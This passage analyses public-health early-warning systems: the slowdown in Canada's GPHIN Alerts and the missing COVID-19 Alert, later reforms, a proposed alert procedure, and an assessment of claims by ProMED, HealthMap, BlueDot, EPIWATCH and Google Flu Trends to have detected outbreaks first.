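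| Most other years of the decade | 21 to 90 | Various |
| 2019 | 1 | An Ebola-like illness in Uganda (May) |
| 2020 | 2 | A virus spread by tick bites in China (August), and one more in November |

The auditors counted only one Alert for 2020, presumably because their audit period ended before November. The fairest comparison is with 2015 to 2018, when GPHIN issued 21 to 61 Alerts a year. It issued 887 in 2009, but mostly because of a single pandemic.

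Sources disagree about when Alerts began to need senior management's approval. The Auditor General found that the agency introduced this requirement in 2018. The final report of the Public Health Agency of Canada panel puts the decision in early 2019 and specifies that approval rose to the vice-president level. The panel's evidence is a set of e-mails from early April 2019 in which analysts and managers discuss a change that was still pending. Both dates could be right if managers made the decision in 2018 and put it into effect some months later.

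The counts suggest that Alerts had slowed before those e-mails. GPHIN issued none between January and April 2019, although even at 21 a year it would normally have issued about five by the end of March. The interim report concludes that somebody directed a pause in Alerts, and that the level of approval required rose and fell again at least once. But the panel found no document recording who asked for the changes, when, or why. Analysts received no written instructions on how to get an Alert approved under the new rules, and nobody told GPHIN's subscribers that anything had changed.

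Refusals explain only a small part of the fall in Alerts. The panel received three examples of Alerts that analysts had recommended but managers had not issued. In one case, new information contradicted the report while the Alert was waiting for approval, so the team withdrew it. In another, local health authorities had already reported the event. In the third, the director general decided against the Alert and gave no reason. At the slowest earlier rate, GPHIN would have issued about 42 Alerts over the two years, but it issued three. Even if the panel's examples were incomplete, most of the missing Alerts left no record, probably because analysts had stopped proposing them.

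### Why managers wanted more control

Some senior leaders worried that readers abroad would take an Alert as the Canadian government's official position on another country's outbreak. The panel also heard a few complaints that Alerts had been premature or unnecessary. Agency officials told the auditors that the new rule was meant to make sure the right people knew about emerging issues and responded to them.

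These are reasonable worries. An e-mail from a government agency about unconfirmed deaths in another country can offend that country's government and, like the plague reports from Surat, alarm its trading partners. The word "Alert" also implies that GPHIN has checked the information more thoroughly than it has.

The panel called the concerns valid but did not think they justified changing Canada's approach to international surveillance. Some senior managers directly responsible for GPHIN could not tell the panel what Alerts were for or who received them. Managers had changed often over the previous five years, and the panel thought too few of them had public health expertise. Most recipients were foreign health officials who expected early and uncertain information. A manager who did not know this could easily have mistaken an Alert for a diplomatic statement. The panel also noted that analysts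 had sometimes resisted changes that may have been justified.

Requiring a vice-president's approval was also a poor way to solve the problems managers had identified. According to the Auditor General, each Alert already carried a note on how far to trust its source, such as a warning that the information was unconfirmed and came from local media. It would have been easy to add a sentence saying that the Alert did not represent the government's position. Leaders who wanted to know about emerging issues could have received every Alert without approving it.

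Senior approval also takes time. GPHIN's analysts are on duty for 100 hours a week, so a manager who works 40 hours is away for at least 60 of them. During those hours, somebody has to telephone the manager at home or wait.

The approver's incentives matter too. A vice-president who signs a false Alert may have to explain it to the minister, but is unlikely to have to explain failing to send one that was needed. When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule sets the threshold for an Alert at about a 2 per cent chance of a real outbreak. An approver who fears both mistakes equally will require a 50 per cent chance, which few first reports of an outbreak reach.

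GPHIN's written procedure of October 2020 made a director responsible for approving Alerts. The panel welcomed the procedure, suggested that GPHIN's own manager might be the right person to approve Alerts, and recommended that Alerts remain one of GPHIN's core functions.

### What foreign recipients heard about COVID-19

When GPHIN's duty analyst found the first reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, the team put them in the Daily Report of 31 December 2019, which went only to Canadian officials. GPHIN did not send an Alert at that point, nor when the virus spread beyond China, nor when Canada confirmed its first case. About 520 people outside Canada were on the list for Alerts, most of them working for governments. They could have searched GPHIN's database, but they would have needed to know what to look for.

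The agency's criteria called for an Alert when an unusual event had the potential for serious impact or spread, and the outbreak clearly met them. Officials told the Auditor General that an Alert was unnecessary because other international sources had already shared the news by the end of December. They also confirmed that GPHIN's analysts had not proposed one.

So no manager blocked an Alert about COVID-19. The earlier restrictions may still have contributed to the lack of one, since analysts who had sent one Alert all year had little reason to expect approval for another. Or the analysts may have agreed with the officials that the news was already out. Neither the auditors nor the panel established which explanation is correct.

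It is also unclear how much harm the missing Alert did. ProMED and BlueDot detected the outbreak on the same day as GPHIN, so many of the 520 probably heard about it from someone else. The interim report says only that some jurisdictions received no early signal directly from GPHIN and would have relied on other systems. Still, withholding an alert because others have reported the outbreak is risky as a general rule. Having several warning systems gives no protection if each operator stays silent because it assumes the others have issued a warning.

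The Auditor General recommended that the agency use GPHIN properly to give early warning and that it clarify who decides on Alerts. The agency agreed, but replied that GPHIN had performed its key function of providing early warning within Canada. In this reply, the agency defended the Daily Report but left out the foreign officials who made up more than half of the Alert list. If it no longer considered warning them part of GPHIN's purpose, it should have told them.

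### From a signal to a risk assessment

Within Canada, the news reached senior health officials quickly. The agency's president and its Chief Public Health Officer acted on a GPHIN report on the morning of 1 January, and the provinces' chief medical officers heard the next day. The longer delay came afterwards, in judging how dangerous the outbreak could become.

The agency's specialist teams, not GPHIN, assess risk, and each team is responsible for particular diseases or for diseases that spread in a particular way. A pneumonia of unknown cause that may or may not spread between people does not clearly belong to any of them. The panel warned that the agency could lose critical time deciding which team should handle it. No office co-ordinated the teams' assessments. Overall responsibility appeared to lie with the Chief Public Health Officer, but the law was unclear.

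The agency once had a partial solution, the Medical Officer on-Call scheme, which let a doctor quickly assess a new threat outside working hours, or when no team had clear responsibility for it, and escalate it according to agreed triggers. The scheme had ended by the time of the review. The underlying problem was also well known. An auditor's report had called for integrated risk assessment in 2008, and the agency had promised a framework by 2009.

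The agency produced five rapid risk assessments of COVID-19 between January and mid-March 2020. The first four rated the overall impact as low. The Auditor General found that the assessment method was still a pilot that nobody had formally evaluated or approved. It was designed to judge an outbreak at a single point in time and to trigger a fuller assessment if necessary. Once the agency activated its emergency plan on 15 January, its guidance called for an assessment of whether the disease could become a pandemic and how it would affect Canada, but the agency never carried one out.

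The "low" ratings may have been a fair assessment of present risk, which is what the assessors were rating. Very few people in Canada were infected in January, so the immediate risk to an average resident was small. But present risk is a poor guide to a disease that spreads fast. Canada had 138 confirmed cases on 12 March and 401 on 16 March, so the count was doubling about every 2.6 days, though more testing may explain some of the rise. At that rate, cases would increase more than sixfold in a week.

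The auditors also read the minutes of the agency's two main pandemic committees and found little discussion of why the rating remained low. On 12 March, provincial and territorial health officials called for aggressive measures, including mandatory quarantine for international travellers. On 15 March, the Chief Public Health Officer asked staff to raise the rating, and it rose to high in the next day's assessment.

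GPHIN's signal reached the agency's leaders in less than two days, but the risk rating did not change for almost eleven more weeks. Canada did respond in the meantime, activating its emergency operations centre in January and expanding the response later that month. Still, a better risk assessment could have led Canada to take the threat seriously weeks sooner, whereas a faster Alert could have saved only hours.

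### Correcting an Alert that proves false

After issuing an Alert, GPHIN's analysts look for further articles until the event is resolved. At the time of the review, they put what they found in the Daily Report. If an Alert later turned out to be false, Canadian readers would probably learn this from the Daily Report, but foreign recipients would hear nothing more from GPHIN unless they searched the database themselves.

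GPHIN often did not know the outcome either. WHO verifies events abroad, and the agency's specialist teams verify those in Canada, but neither had a regular way to report the result to GPHIN. A "send correction" button alone would not have been enough, because the people who verify an event also have to tell the people who issued the warning what they found.

False alarms do more harm when nobody corrects them. If one in ten of the 520 foreign recipients assigns one person to follow up an Alert, each day of delay in telling them it was false wastes 52 person-days of work. Some may also have warned hospitals or begun screening travellers. Recipients who never learn how Alerts turn out cannot judge how often GPHIN is right, so they may trust its next Alert too much or too little.

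A prompt correction reduces the harm of a false alarm, which makes it reasonable to send warnings on weaker evidence. Managers who worried about premature Alerts therefore had a good reason to improve corrections. Requiring a vice-president's approval reduced the number of false Alerts only by stopping nearly all Alerts. The panel recommended that GPHIN state how much analysis each product had received, and that the agency consider sending foreign subscribers the Daily Report or something similar.

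### How WHO escalates a warning

WHO's process has more formal steps. WHO first asks the country concerned to verify a signal. It can then post a notice on its Event Information Site, a secure website for the office that each state designates to deal with WHO on health emergencies. For the most serious events, WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The table compares WHO's steps in early 2020 with Canada's own risk rating.

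| Date in 2020 | WHO | Canada's overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Posts its first notice, with too little information to judge the overall risk | |
| 12 January | Updates the notice to report a new coronavirus | |
| 30 January | Declares an international emergency | Low |
| 28 February | Raises the global risk to "very high" | Low |
| 11 March | Describes the outbreak as a pandemic | Low |
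| 16 March | | High |

WHO's system has one clear advantage over GPHIN's Alerts, because national offices can read updates on the same site as the original notice. But the site is closed to the public, including most doctors and researchers. Nor does a declaration oblige other countries to reach the same judgement about their own risk. Canada kept its rating at low for more than six weeks after the strongest formal warning that WHO could give. (WHO was judging the danger to the world and Canada the danger at home, so the two ratings could reasonably have differed for a while.)

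The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up to examine the handling of COVID-19, said in a January 2021 progress report, quoted by the Canadian panel, that "the global pandemic alert system is not fit for purpose". The Independent Panel's final report, in May 2021, called for a new global surveillance system, based on full transparency, that would detect possible outbreaks and ensure that people verify and act on the signals, both at "near-instantaneous speed".

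Computers can detect and forward reports almost instantly, but verifying them may require a doctor to visit patients or a laboratory to run tests. The Independent Panel was right to treat detection and action as parts of one system, though speed alone would not have changed Canada's rating.

In October, WHO (2026) launched a strategy for its pandemic intelligence hub, which aims for every country to be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance by 2030. That is extremely ambitious, given that Africa CDC took more than a week to detect most events in 2022. The target sensibly includes understanding, so a country could not meet it just by collecting signals faster.

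### What Canada has changed since the review

The panel made 36 recommendations in 2021. An agency official later told MPs that there was an action plan to address all of them, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Most of the evidence on what followed comes from two internal evaluations by the Public Health Agency of Canada from 2025, *Evaluation of the Emergency Preparedness and Response Program (2019-2020 to 2023-2024)* and *Evaluation of the Corporate Data and Surveillance Modernization Activities*. They cover work up to 2024, so they don't show how many recommendations the agency had completed by 2026.

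| Recommendation | Reported progress |
|---|---|
| Keep Alerts, and review the terminology | The agency kept them and now calls them "early-warning notifications" |
| Consider a regular report for foreign subscribers | GPHIN introduced an Emerging Issue Report for Canadian and international readers |
| Invite provinces and territories to use GPHIN | All their public health organisations are now users, and the total number of users has doubled to more than 1,700 |
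| Create a risk assessment office | A new centre started work in April 2022 and completed 14 risk assessments by March 2024 |
| Connect GPHIN to risk assessment | GPHIN now flags signals for other surveillance and risk assessment teams |
| Evaluate GPHIN's products regularly | The agency planned to create an evaluation framework by April 2025 |
| Restore the technical adviser's post | The agency told MPs that it was moving to hire one |
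| Build a more flexible platform | A project to replace the platform has fallen behind schedule |

This is substantial progress, especially the new risk assessment centre and the new report for readers abroad. The new name should also make people less likely to mistake an unverified signal for an official position. But in April 2024, seven of GPHIN's 25 funded projects were still moderately behind schedule. Neither the new name nor the new report guarantees that everyone who receives a warning will also receive the correction.

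The gap for diseases of unknown origin may not have fully closed. According to the emergency preparedness evaluation, the specialist team responsible for a threat starts the assessment, and the new centre compiles the results weekly. The panel had wanted a daily cycle and an office that could take on events that didn't clearly belong to any team. During the 2023 wildfires, officials were at first unsure who should lead the response, because the Public Health Agency leads on natural events, Health Canada leads on chemical ones, and wildfire smoke is both. The agency has since changed its procedures to settle such questions earlier.

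The evaluation also reports that GPHIN sent all its notifications and alerts within the required time in 2023–24, up from 90 per cent the year before. This figure is a useful measure of delivery, but it covers only the warnings GPHIN sent. An organisation that sent one alert a year, on time, would score 100 per cent. It would be more informative to publish how many events met the criteria, how many led to an alert, and how long each decision took.

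### A procedure for issuing alerts

Most of GPHIN's problems could have been fixed at little expense. The following procedure would suit a small team that sends early, unverified warnings to a closed list of professional readers.

1. Write down which events qualify for an alert, and record a decision on every event that meets the criteria, even if nobody proposes an alert. A log of refusals alone would contain nothing about COVID-19, because GPHIN's analysts never proposed an Alert. "Others have already reported it" should count as a reason only if the team knows that its own recipients have seen those reports.

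2. Name one approver and one deputy for each shift, at the lowest level that fully understands the product. Senior leaders should receive each alert when everybody else does, without having to approve it.

3. Give the approver a time limit, such as two hours, and decide in advance what happens when it runs out. For a closed list of health officials, the senior analyst on duty should then be free to send the alert. For a public warning, which can do far more damage if it is false, the analyst should instead call somebody more senior.

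4. Require a written reason for every refusal, and have somebody outside the chain of approval check the refusals against later events every three months. If four out of 20 refused alerts turn out to have been real outbreaks, 20 per cent of the refusals were mistakes in hindsight, and an approver who was supposed to act on a 2 per cent chance has been far too cautious.

5. State in each alert what the team knows, how it knows it, and what it has not checked. An alert about the fruit-packing plant might read: "One local radio station reports 11 workers ill and two dead. We have not verified this. The cause is unknown. This is not a government position. Next update by 6 pm tomorrow."

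6. Name the team that must assess the risk, and give it a deadline. If nobody knows the cause, a duty medical officer should take the case and keep it until another team accepts it in writing. The assessment should cover how bad the event could become as well as how bad it is now.

7. Send every update to everyone who received the original alert, including a final message that says whether the event was real, false or never resolved. Whoever verifies the event should have to report the result to the team that issued the alert.

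8. Send recipients a monthly count of alerts, even when it is zero, and tell them about any change in the rules for approval. Otherwise they cannot tell a quiet month from a service that has stopped working. GPHIN used to issue roughly two to five Alerts a month, so three months without one should have led somebody to ask why.

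## Checking claims that a system warned first

After almost every large outbreak, somebody claims that one system detected it first. Governments and customers may rely on such claims when deciding which systems to pay for. But "first" can mean the first analyst to notice a rumour, the first message sent, or the first message the public could read. Six questions help to distinguish these.

1. What did the operator issue, and when? Ask for the original message, with its time stamp and time zone. An article that software collected but nobody passed on is not a warning.
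2. Who received it? A private e-mail to clients and a public post can go out in the same minute and have very different effects.
3. How urgent did the message make the event sound? One line in a long list is a weaker warning than a telephone call at midnight.
4. How many similar warnings came to nothing? A service that reports every cluster of pneumonia will eventually report the first cluster of a pandemic.
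5. What did other people already know? A system can be ahead of WHO's public announcement and still be behind the local hospital, the health ministry and the newspapers.
6. Did anybody act sooner because of it? Look for a dated decision, such as an order for masks, and ask whether the same people would have heard from someone else within hours.

Most claims are based only on the answer to the first question, compared with the date of WHO's public announcement. A system can easily warn before that date, because WHO has to seek verification before making an announcement.

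### The first reports of COVID-19

Press accounts of the first COVID-19 warnings mix New York and Wuhan time, which are 13 hours apart, so the table below gives both. ProMED's time is the timestamp on its post, *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019). The Public Health Agency of Canada panel took GPHIN's times from internal documents. AP, the US news agency, reported the time of HealthMap's alert, and Warner reported BlueDot's in *Coronavirus*.

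It is less certain when ProMED first heard the news. AP reports that Marjorie Pollack, a New York epidemiologist and ProMED's deputy editor, was already at work four hours before HealthMap's alert. McKenna (2020), in *How ProMED Crowdsourced the Arrival of Covid-19 and SARS*, reports that the tip arrived at about 8:30 pm.

| New York time | Wuhan time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December, morning | 30 December, evening | An urgent notice from Wuhan's health authority about pneumonia of unknown cause spreads online |
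| 7:10 to 8:30 pm | 31 December, 8:10 to 9:30 am | A contact e-mails Pollack about the notice |
| 10:30 pm | 11:30 am | GPHIN's duty analyst finds a news report |
| 11:12 pm | 12:12 pm | HealthMap sends an alert |
| 11:59 pm | 12:59 pm | ProMED publishes its post |
| 31 December, 8:30 am | 9:30 pm | GPHIN's Daily Report goes to Canadian officials |
| 10:00 am | 11:00 pm | BlueDot notifies its clients |
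| 1 January, about 9 am | | Canada's senior health officials receive a special report from GPHIN and act on it |
| 3 January | | Canada asks WHO for more information |
| 5 January | | WHO publishes its first public notice |

All of these warnings depended on people in Wuhan. Health officials there wrote the notice, and somebody put a picture of it online. Pollack's contact, who reads Chinese, saw a social media post about it and e-mailed her. In an interview with the Oliver Wyman Forum (2020), Pollack recalled that her team did not know whether the picture was real. ProMED does not publish a rumour without a second source, so the team looked for one and found it in a Chinese business newspaper. The newspaper's reporter had telephoned the city's health hotline, where staff confirmed that the document was genuine.

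ProMED's post quoted two Chinese news stories in rough machine translation, one of which included an official count of 27 cases, seven of them critical. Below them, the moderator wrote that the social media activity was very reminiscent of the rumours at the start of SARS. The moderator also noted that doctors had diagnosed plague in Inner Mongolia the month before, and asked whether anybody had ruled out legionnaires' disease. The moderator then requested the patients' ages, contacts and symptoms, so a doctor with information about the outbreak would have known what to send.

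HealthMap's alert was a single line. According to a *Science* article republished by the Pulitzer Center (2020), it mentioned seven people in critical condition and rated the urgency at three out of five.

### Which system was first

The operators of three systems could each claim to have been first on 30 December. ProMED's Pollack heard the news before anyone at the other two systems is known to have noticed it. HealthMap sent the first alert, and ProMED sent the first alert detailed enough for a doctor to use. GPHIN's analyst noticed the outbreak 42 minutes before HealthMap's alert but, as far as the Canadian panel's timeline shows, GPHIN told nobody outside its team until the next morning.

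HealthMap sent its alert 47 minutes before ProMED, not the half-hour that press accounts usually give. But HealthMap's alert was not the first public report outside mainland China. Before it went out, GPHIN's analyst had found an English-language report of the outbreak in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. According to the Alabama Digital Humanities Center, the director of FluTrackers, a volunteer website, remembers checking the site at 11:40 pm and finding that a member had posted a Hong Kong news report. That post may also have appeared before HealthMap's alert.

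| System | Time from noticing to sending | Recipients | Stated urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMED | 3.5 to 5 hours | Anyone, including about 80,000 subscribers | Request for information, with a comparison to SARS |
| GPHIN | 10 hours | Just under 500 Canadian officials | An item in the Daily Report, but no Alert |
| HealthMap | Not reported | Anyone | 3 out of 5 |
| BlueDot | Up to 2 hours | Clients in 12 countries | More than 20 cases, "with no cause yet identified" |

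A score of three out of five is hard to interpret without knowing how many other alerts received it. If a third of HealthMap's alerts scored three or more, then at the rate of 133.5 alerts a day that Keller and colleagues reported in 2009, about 45 would have done so that day. AP found that HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise the importance of this alert. The Next Web's headline, *AI sent first coronavirus alert, but underestimated the danger* (2020), is therefore fair. However, HealthMap's software had only a short news report to go on, whereas Pollack had the same facts and also remembered SARS.

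The 47 minutes probably made no difference to anyone. Helen Branswell, an experienced infectious-disease reporter, opened ProMED's e-mail on New Year's Eve, about 12 hours after Pollack sent it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). She saw the danger at once and wrote on Twitter that the notice was "giving me #SARS flashbacks". If the e-mail had arrived 47 minutes earlier, she would presumably have opened it at the same time.

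ProMED's comparison with SARS was correct, but ProMED also publishes requests for information about illnesses that turn out to be less serious. In November 2023 it issued a notice about "undiagnosed pneumonia" in children in China. Greek City Times (2023) introduced the notice by recalling the 2019 post. No pandemic followed, but the notice was a reasonable request for information, and anyone who counts the 2019 post as a success should count the 2023 notice too.

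### BlueDot's reputation for being first

BlueDot was the last of the four systems to send its first message about the Wuhan outbreak, ten hours after ProMED's post and about 90 minutes after GPHIN's Daily Report. It still became famous for its early warning, largely through articles such as Niiler's *An AI Epidemiologist Sent the First Warnings of the Wuhan Virus*, which dated BlueDot's message to 31 December and WHO's public notice to 9 January.

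The nine-day lead over WHO is also wrong. CDC's *Outbreak of Pneumonia of Unknown Etiology (PUE) in Wuhan, China* links to an update that WHO posted on 5 January, which cuts the lead to five days. Even then, the comparison is between BlueDot's private message to clients and a public WHO update. China reported the outbreak to WHO on 31 December, so WHO's staff knew about it at roughly the same time as BlueDot's clients. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019* (2019) reported that Hong Kong's health officials published a statement that day with the number of patients and their condition.

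The Canadian panel wrote that BlueDot identified the outbreak on 30 December, the same day as GPHIN. But TWIML AI's *How AI Predicted the Coronavirus Outbreak with Kamran Khan*, based on an interview with BlueDot's founder, gives 31 December. So does CBS News' *The computer algorithm that was among the first to detect the coronavirus*, which also reported that BlueDot warned clients within two hours of detecting the outbreak. If it did, BlueDot detected the outbreak at about 8 am or later. Its software checks around 100,000 websites every 15 minutes, day and night, so frequent scanning did not guarantee an early warning.

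BlueDot's COVID-19 alert came before WHO's public notice, but BlueDot learned of the outbreak from journalists who were quoting officials. A Chinese business paper's report of 27 cases triggered the alert, and ProMED's post shows that the figure came from an official report in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan. CBS News nevertheless told viewers that BlueDot's computer "doesn't rely on official statements", and University of Toronto Magazine's *A Sentinel for Global Health* credits BlueDot with beating official reports of COVID-19.

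BlueDot has a better claim to have forecast where the virus would go. Isaac Bogoch, a Toronto physician who worked with Khan, told AP that the busiest air routes from Wuhan led to Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong, and that cases appeared there a few days later. CBS News reported that BlueDot used mobile-phone data to identify 12 of the 20 cities the outbreak would hit first. This was useful information that ProMED's post lacked. The result would be stronger if BlueDot had shown how many of the 20 cities a plain list of the busiest routes would have included.

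The one witness to earlier action is Michael Gardam, an infectious-disease doctor at a Toronto hospital that subscribed to BlueDot. He told CBS News that the warning helped the hospital make many decisions "a little bit earlier", and mentioned thinking about supplies. This is more evidence of benefit than most warnings have, and buying masks in January would have helped a hospital a great deal. But Gardam gave no dates for the decisions, and the same news was free on ProMED. BlueDot may have helped mainly by sending a busy doctor the one report that mattered. Khan himself was modest about the warning, telling Warner, "We didn't know it was going to turn into a global outbreak".

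It is harder to show that ProMED's post changed what governments did. Pollack thinks ProMED's reports helped prompt China's official one. In 2019, however, ProMED's post already quoted the official count of 27 cases, so it cannot have caused China to publish that count. It may have led WHO to ask about the outbreak sooner. Officials elsewhere heard the warning and still judged the danger small. In its first assessment, the *Threat Assessment Brief*, ECDC rated the likelihood of the infection reaching the EU as low because it had seen no sign of spread between people and no cases outside China.

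### How much time faster software could have saved

The notice had been spreading online since the evening of 30 December in Wuhan, 12 to 18 hours before HealthMap's alert. Software that found and interpreted the notice immediately could have saved most of that time. It could not have saved more unless somebody had written about the outbreak earlier.

People in Wuhan knew about the virus days before the automated warning. According to an account reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Wuhan Central Hospital admitted a 65-year-old man with pneumonia on 18 December. When antibiotics failed, doctors sent a sample from his lungs to a biotechnology company, and on 27 December they learned that he had a new coronavirus closely related to the one that causes SARS. Li Wenliang, a doctor at the same hospital, warned former classmates in a private chat group on 30 December, and the authorities summoned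 him for questioning hours later.

The first public sign of the outbreak appeared about three days after the laboratory result and 12 days after the patient was admitted. The first messages from the four systems were less than 11 hours apart. A rule requiring hospitals to report such a result immediately, and protection for doctors who talk about it, would have gained far more time than better software.

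GPHIN later searched its own data and found no earlier sign of the outbreak, and the Public Health Agency of Canada panel saw no evidence that GPHIN could have detected it sooner. The search supports that conclusion for the news sources GPHIN collects, but it doesn't rule out earlier signs in Chinese social media or in messages between doctors. Pollack's tip came from social media and reached her at least two hours before GPHIN's analyst saw the story in the news.

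The four detections were not independent. HealthMap helps to run ProMED's website, and ProMED's reports feed into the systems of WHO, the Canadian government and BlueDot. On 30 December, all four systems were also picking up news about the same leaked notice. The Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021) correctly credits open-source networks with the first public alerts. But if Wuhan's officials had kept the notice secret for another week, all four detections would probably have come a week later.

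### SARS, H1N1 and Ebola

ProMED's record on SARS looks much like its record on COVID-19. On 10 February 2003 it published an e-mail from Stephen Cunnion, a physician in Maryland. A former neighbour had asked him about an epidemic in Guangzhou, China, where an acquaintance from a teachers' chat room had reported closed hospitals and deaths. ProMED headed the post as a request for information and added a bulletin in which the Hong Kong government mentioned pneumonia on the mainland and told residents not to be "unduly concerned".

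The next day, China's health ministry told WHO about 305 cases, according to Hitt's *Early inklings about SARS*. The timing suggests that the post may have hurried the ministry, as Pollack believes. But officials are unlikely to have found and counted 305 patients overnight, so they must have already known about the outbreak. At most, ProMED got them to disclose it. That would still be valuable, since the disease had been spreading for months in Guangdong, the surrounding province.

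GPHIN may have been earlier than ProMED. McKenna writes that before the ProMED post, the only indication of trouble outside China was "some chatter" picked up by a Health Canada data-mining program, presumably GPHIN. GPHIN did not yet have machine translation, so a Chinese newspaper report would have been slow to reach subscribers, if it reached them at all. McKenna does not date the chatter or mention any warning based on it, so GPHIN cannot be credited with a lead of any particular length.

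Matthew Watson of Johns Hopkins University told McKenna that ProMED had "nailed every coronavirus emergence", meaning SARS in 2003, MERS (another severe respiratory disease) in 2012, and COVID-19. Three out of three is a good record, but a system that misses more than half of such events could match it by luck. The title of ProMED's first MERS post refers to a "human isolate", which means a laboratory had already found the virus in a patient. ProMED told the world about a doctor's discovery, an important service but a different one from detecting an outbreak in rumours.

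The Canadian panel says only that GPHIN "is credited with early detection" of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. It doesn't say when the first signal appeared, who received it or what action followed, so readers cannot check the claim. GPHIN's 887 Alerts that year don't show early detection either, because the total would be the same if analysts had sent every Alert after the pandemic was widely reported.

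HealthMap is often credited with finding Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, nine days before WHO announced the outbreak. The objection is that Guinean health officials had already spoken about it publicly, and HealthMap had found a news report of what they said. HealthMap brought this local announcement to international readers sooner than WHO did. That can help a hospital in another country, but it did not help the first places affected, where the disease had been spreading since about the end of 2013.

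BlueDot's more recent success with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, needs the same scrutiny. The University of Toronto's magazine reports that BlueDot alerted clients to an outbreak in Equatorial Guinea in February 2023, which WHO confirmed with blood tests. Alerts about suspected cases nearly always come before laboratory confirmation, so showing that BlueDot was early would require comparing its alert with the first local report.

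### Signals found with hindsight

Some claims are about warnings that nobody issued at the time. In May 2022, doctors in Britain confirmed a case of mpox, the first of a large international outbreak. Researchers later searched the archive of EPIWATCH, an AI system that scans open sources and passes articles to human analysts, for earlier signs of misdiagnosed cases. They found 775 per cent more reports of rash-like illness between April and July 2022 than in the same months of 2021, according to Public Health Post's *Public Health Surveillance*.

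About two-thirds of the period came after the first British case, when mpox was widely in the news, so this is weaker evidence of a missed warning than it sounds. The reports peaked in early May, around the time doctors confirmed that case, so any useful signal would have to be in the smaller rise beforehand. The researchers also knew to look for fever and rash, while an analyst in April 2022 would have had to watch many symptoms in many countries. Tracking 20 symptoms in 100 countries means checking 2,000 counts a week. If each count has a one-in-1,000 chance of jumping for no important reason, the analyst would see about two false alarms a week, or about 100 a year.

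A fair test would set the search terms and the threshold first, then run them on several years of old data, including years without an mpox outbreak, and publish every alarm. GPHIN's search for early signs of COVID-19 also relied on hindsight, but it found none. Because hindsight makes signals easier to find, that result is more convincing than EPIWATCH's success.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of an automated disease detector. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's Google searches. The CDC publishes the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, but collecting the figures takes about two weeks. People search for their symptoms straight away, so searches might reveal the same trend sooner.

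Google's engineers compared about 50 million common search terms with several years of the CDC's figures and kept the 45 whose popularity most closely tracked those figures. They fitted a formula that converted the share of searches using those terms into an estimate of visits to doctors. The software published new estimates without an epidemiologist reviewing each one.

At first the system worked well, predicting CDC's figures roughly two weeks ahead. But the political scientist David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, they were about double CDC's figures.

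Elad Yom-Tov, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told *Science* about two main causes. Google's researchers had not retrained the system as people changed how they searched, and the software treated searches for news about flu as signs of infection. Suppose that in a normal week 1,000 sick people and 200 healthy people search for flu. The software is calibrated to estimate 1,000 sick people from those 1,200 searches. If frightening headlines lead another 1,200 healthy people to search the next week, the total doubles to 2,400 and the software reports 2,000 sick people, although nobody else has fallen ill.

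Fortune (2020) adds a third cause. One team at Google was trying to help people search for health information, and its work changed the search behaviour that another team was using to measure flu. If a search engine starts suggesting flu-related searches to everyone who types "cough", flu searches rise even if the number of people with flu stays the same.

Flu Trends' defenders were partly right, because searches did contain useful information. Lazer's team showed that combining its estimates with CDC's slightly older figures cut the average error by about half compared with Flu Trends alone, and by about a quarter compared with the older CDC figures alone. But Flu Trends on its own, though faster than CDC, was less accurate than a simple projection from the older CDC figures, which anyone could have made with published data. The projection worked well because flu levels usually change gradually,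 so last month's figure is a good guide to this week's.

Later work supports using several sources together. Roni Rosenfeld and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have won CDC's annual flu-forecasting competition five times with methods that draw on Google searches, Twitter posts, Wikipedia page views and visits to CDC's website. Yom-Tov and colleagues at University College London developed a way to correct for searches prompted by news coverage. Google closed the Flu Trends website in 2015 and passed the technology to HealthMap and other organisations so they could build their own models.

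A human reviewer might have prevented the failure, depending on what they checked. It would have been hard to tell from a single week's estimate that anything was wrong, since flu really does surge in winter. But a reviewer who compared each estimate with CDC's figure when it arrived two weeks later would soon have seen that nearly all the errors went in one direction. John Brownstein, HealthMap's co-founder, told Fortune that operators always have to retune their algorithms because people keep changing what they do online. The most useful reviewer for Flu Trends would have checked its past errors every month and had the authority to retrain it or take it offline.

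The failure of Flu Trends is relevant to any detector that counts articles, posts or complaints, because publicity can raise these counts even when the underlying problem has not changed. It is not good evidence about systems in which people read the reports, such as GPHIN and ProMED, because these look for unusual events, while Flu Trends estimated the level of a familiar disease.

### Faster detection in Africa

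The latest claims concern whole regions. *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence for WHO's Africa office, said such work had cut the time to detect outbreaks from seven days to two. Koua was speaking during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Forty-four of the region's 47 countries now use EIOS.

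In an account of the Congolese outbreak, Koua does not claim that EIOS detected it first. Analysts use EIOS every day to look for new signals in provinces with and without known cases. Other software collects routine reports from clinics, and a mobile-phone system gathers and sorts alerts, including those from the public. Laboratory results go into a shared database, so regional teams can see confirmed cases the same day. Finding the next affected district quickly could save more lives than detecting an outbreak a few days before the news reports it. It would also be easier to measure, because each newly affected district provides another test.

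The fall from seven days to two would be a remarkable improvement if both figures are counted from the first illness. Africa CDC took more than a week to detect most events in 2022, so WHO's Africa office may be including different events or counting from a later date.

The choice of start date can greatly change the measured detection time. Suppose the first patient falls ill on 1 March, a nurse notices a cluster on 9 March, a local radio station reports it on 10 March, and an EIOS user flags the report on 11 March. The detection time is ten days from the first illness, two days from the nurse's observation, and one day from the broadcast.

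Average detection time can also fall without anybody finding a dangerous outbreak sooner. If a region detects ten outbreaks a year, each after seven days, its average is seven days. If it then starts recording 50 minor events that local staff spot after one day, the average for all 60 falls to two days, although the original ten still take seven. Recording more minor events is worthwhile, but the two averages cover different mixes of events. A fair comparison would use the same kinds of outbreak and the same definition of the start date in both periods, and report the median and the slowest cases.

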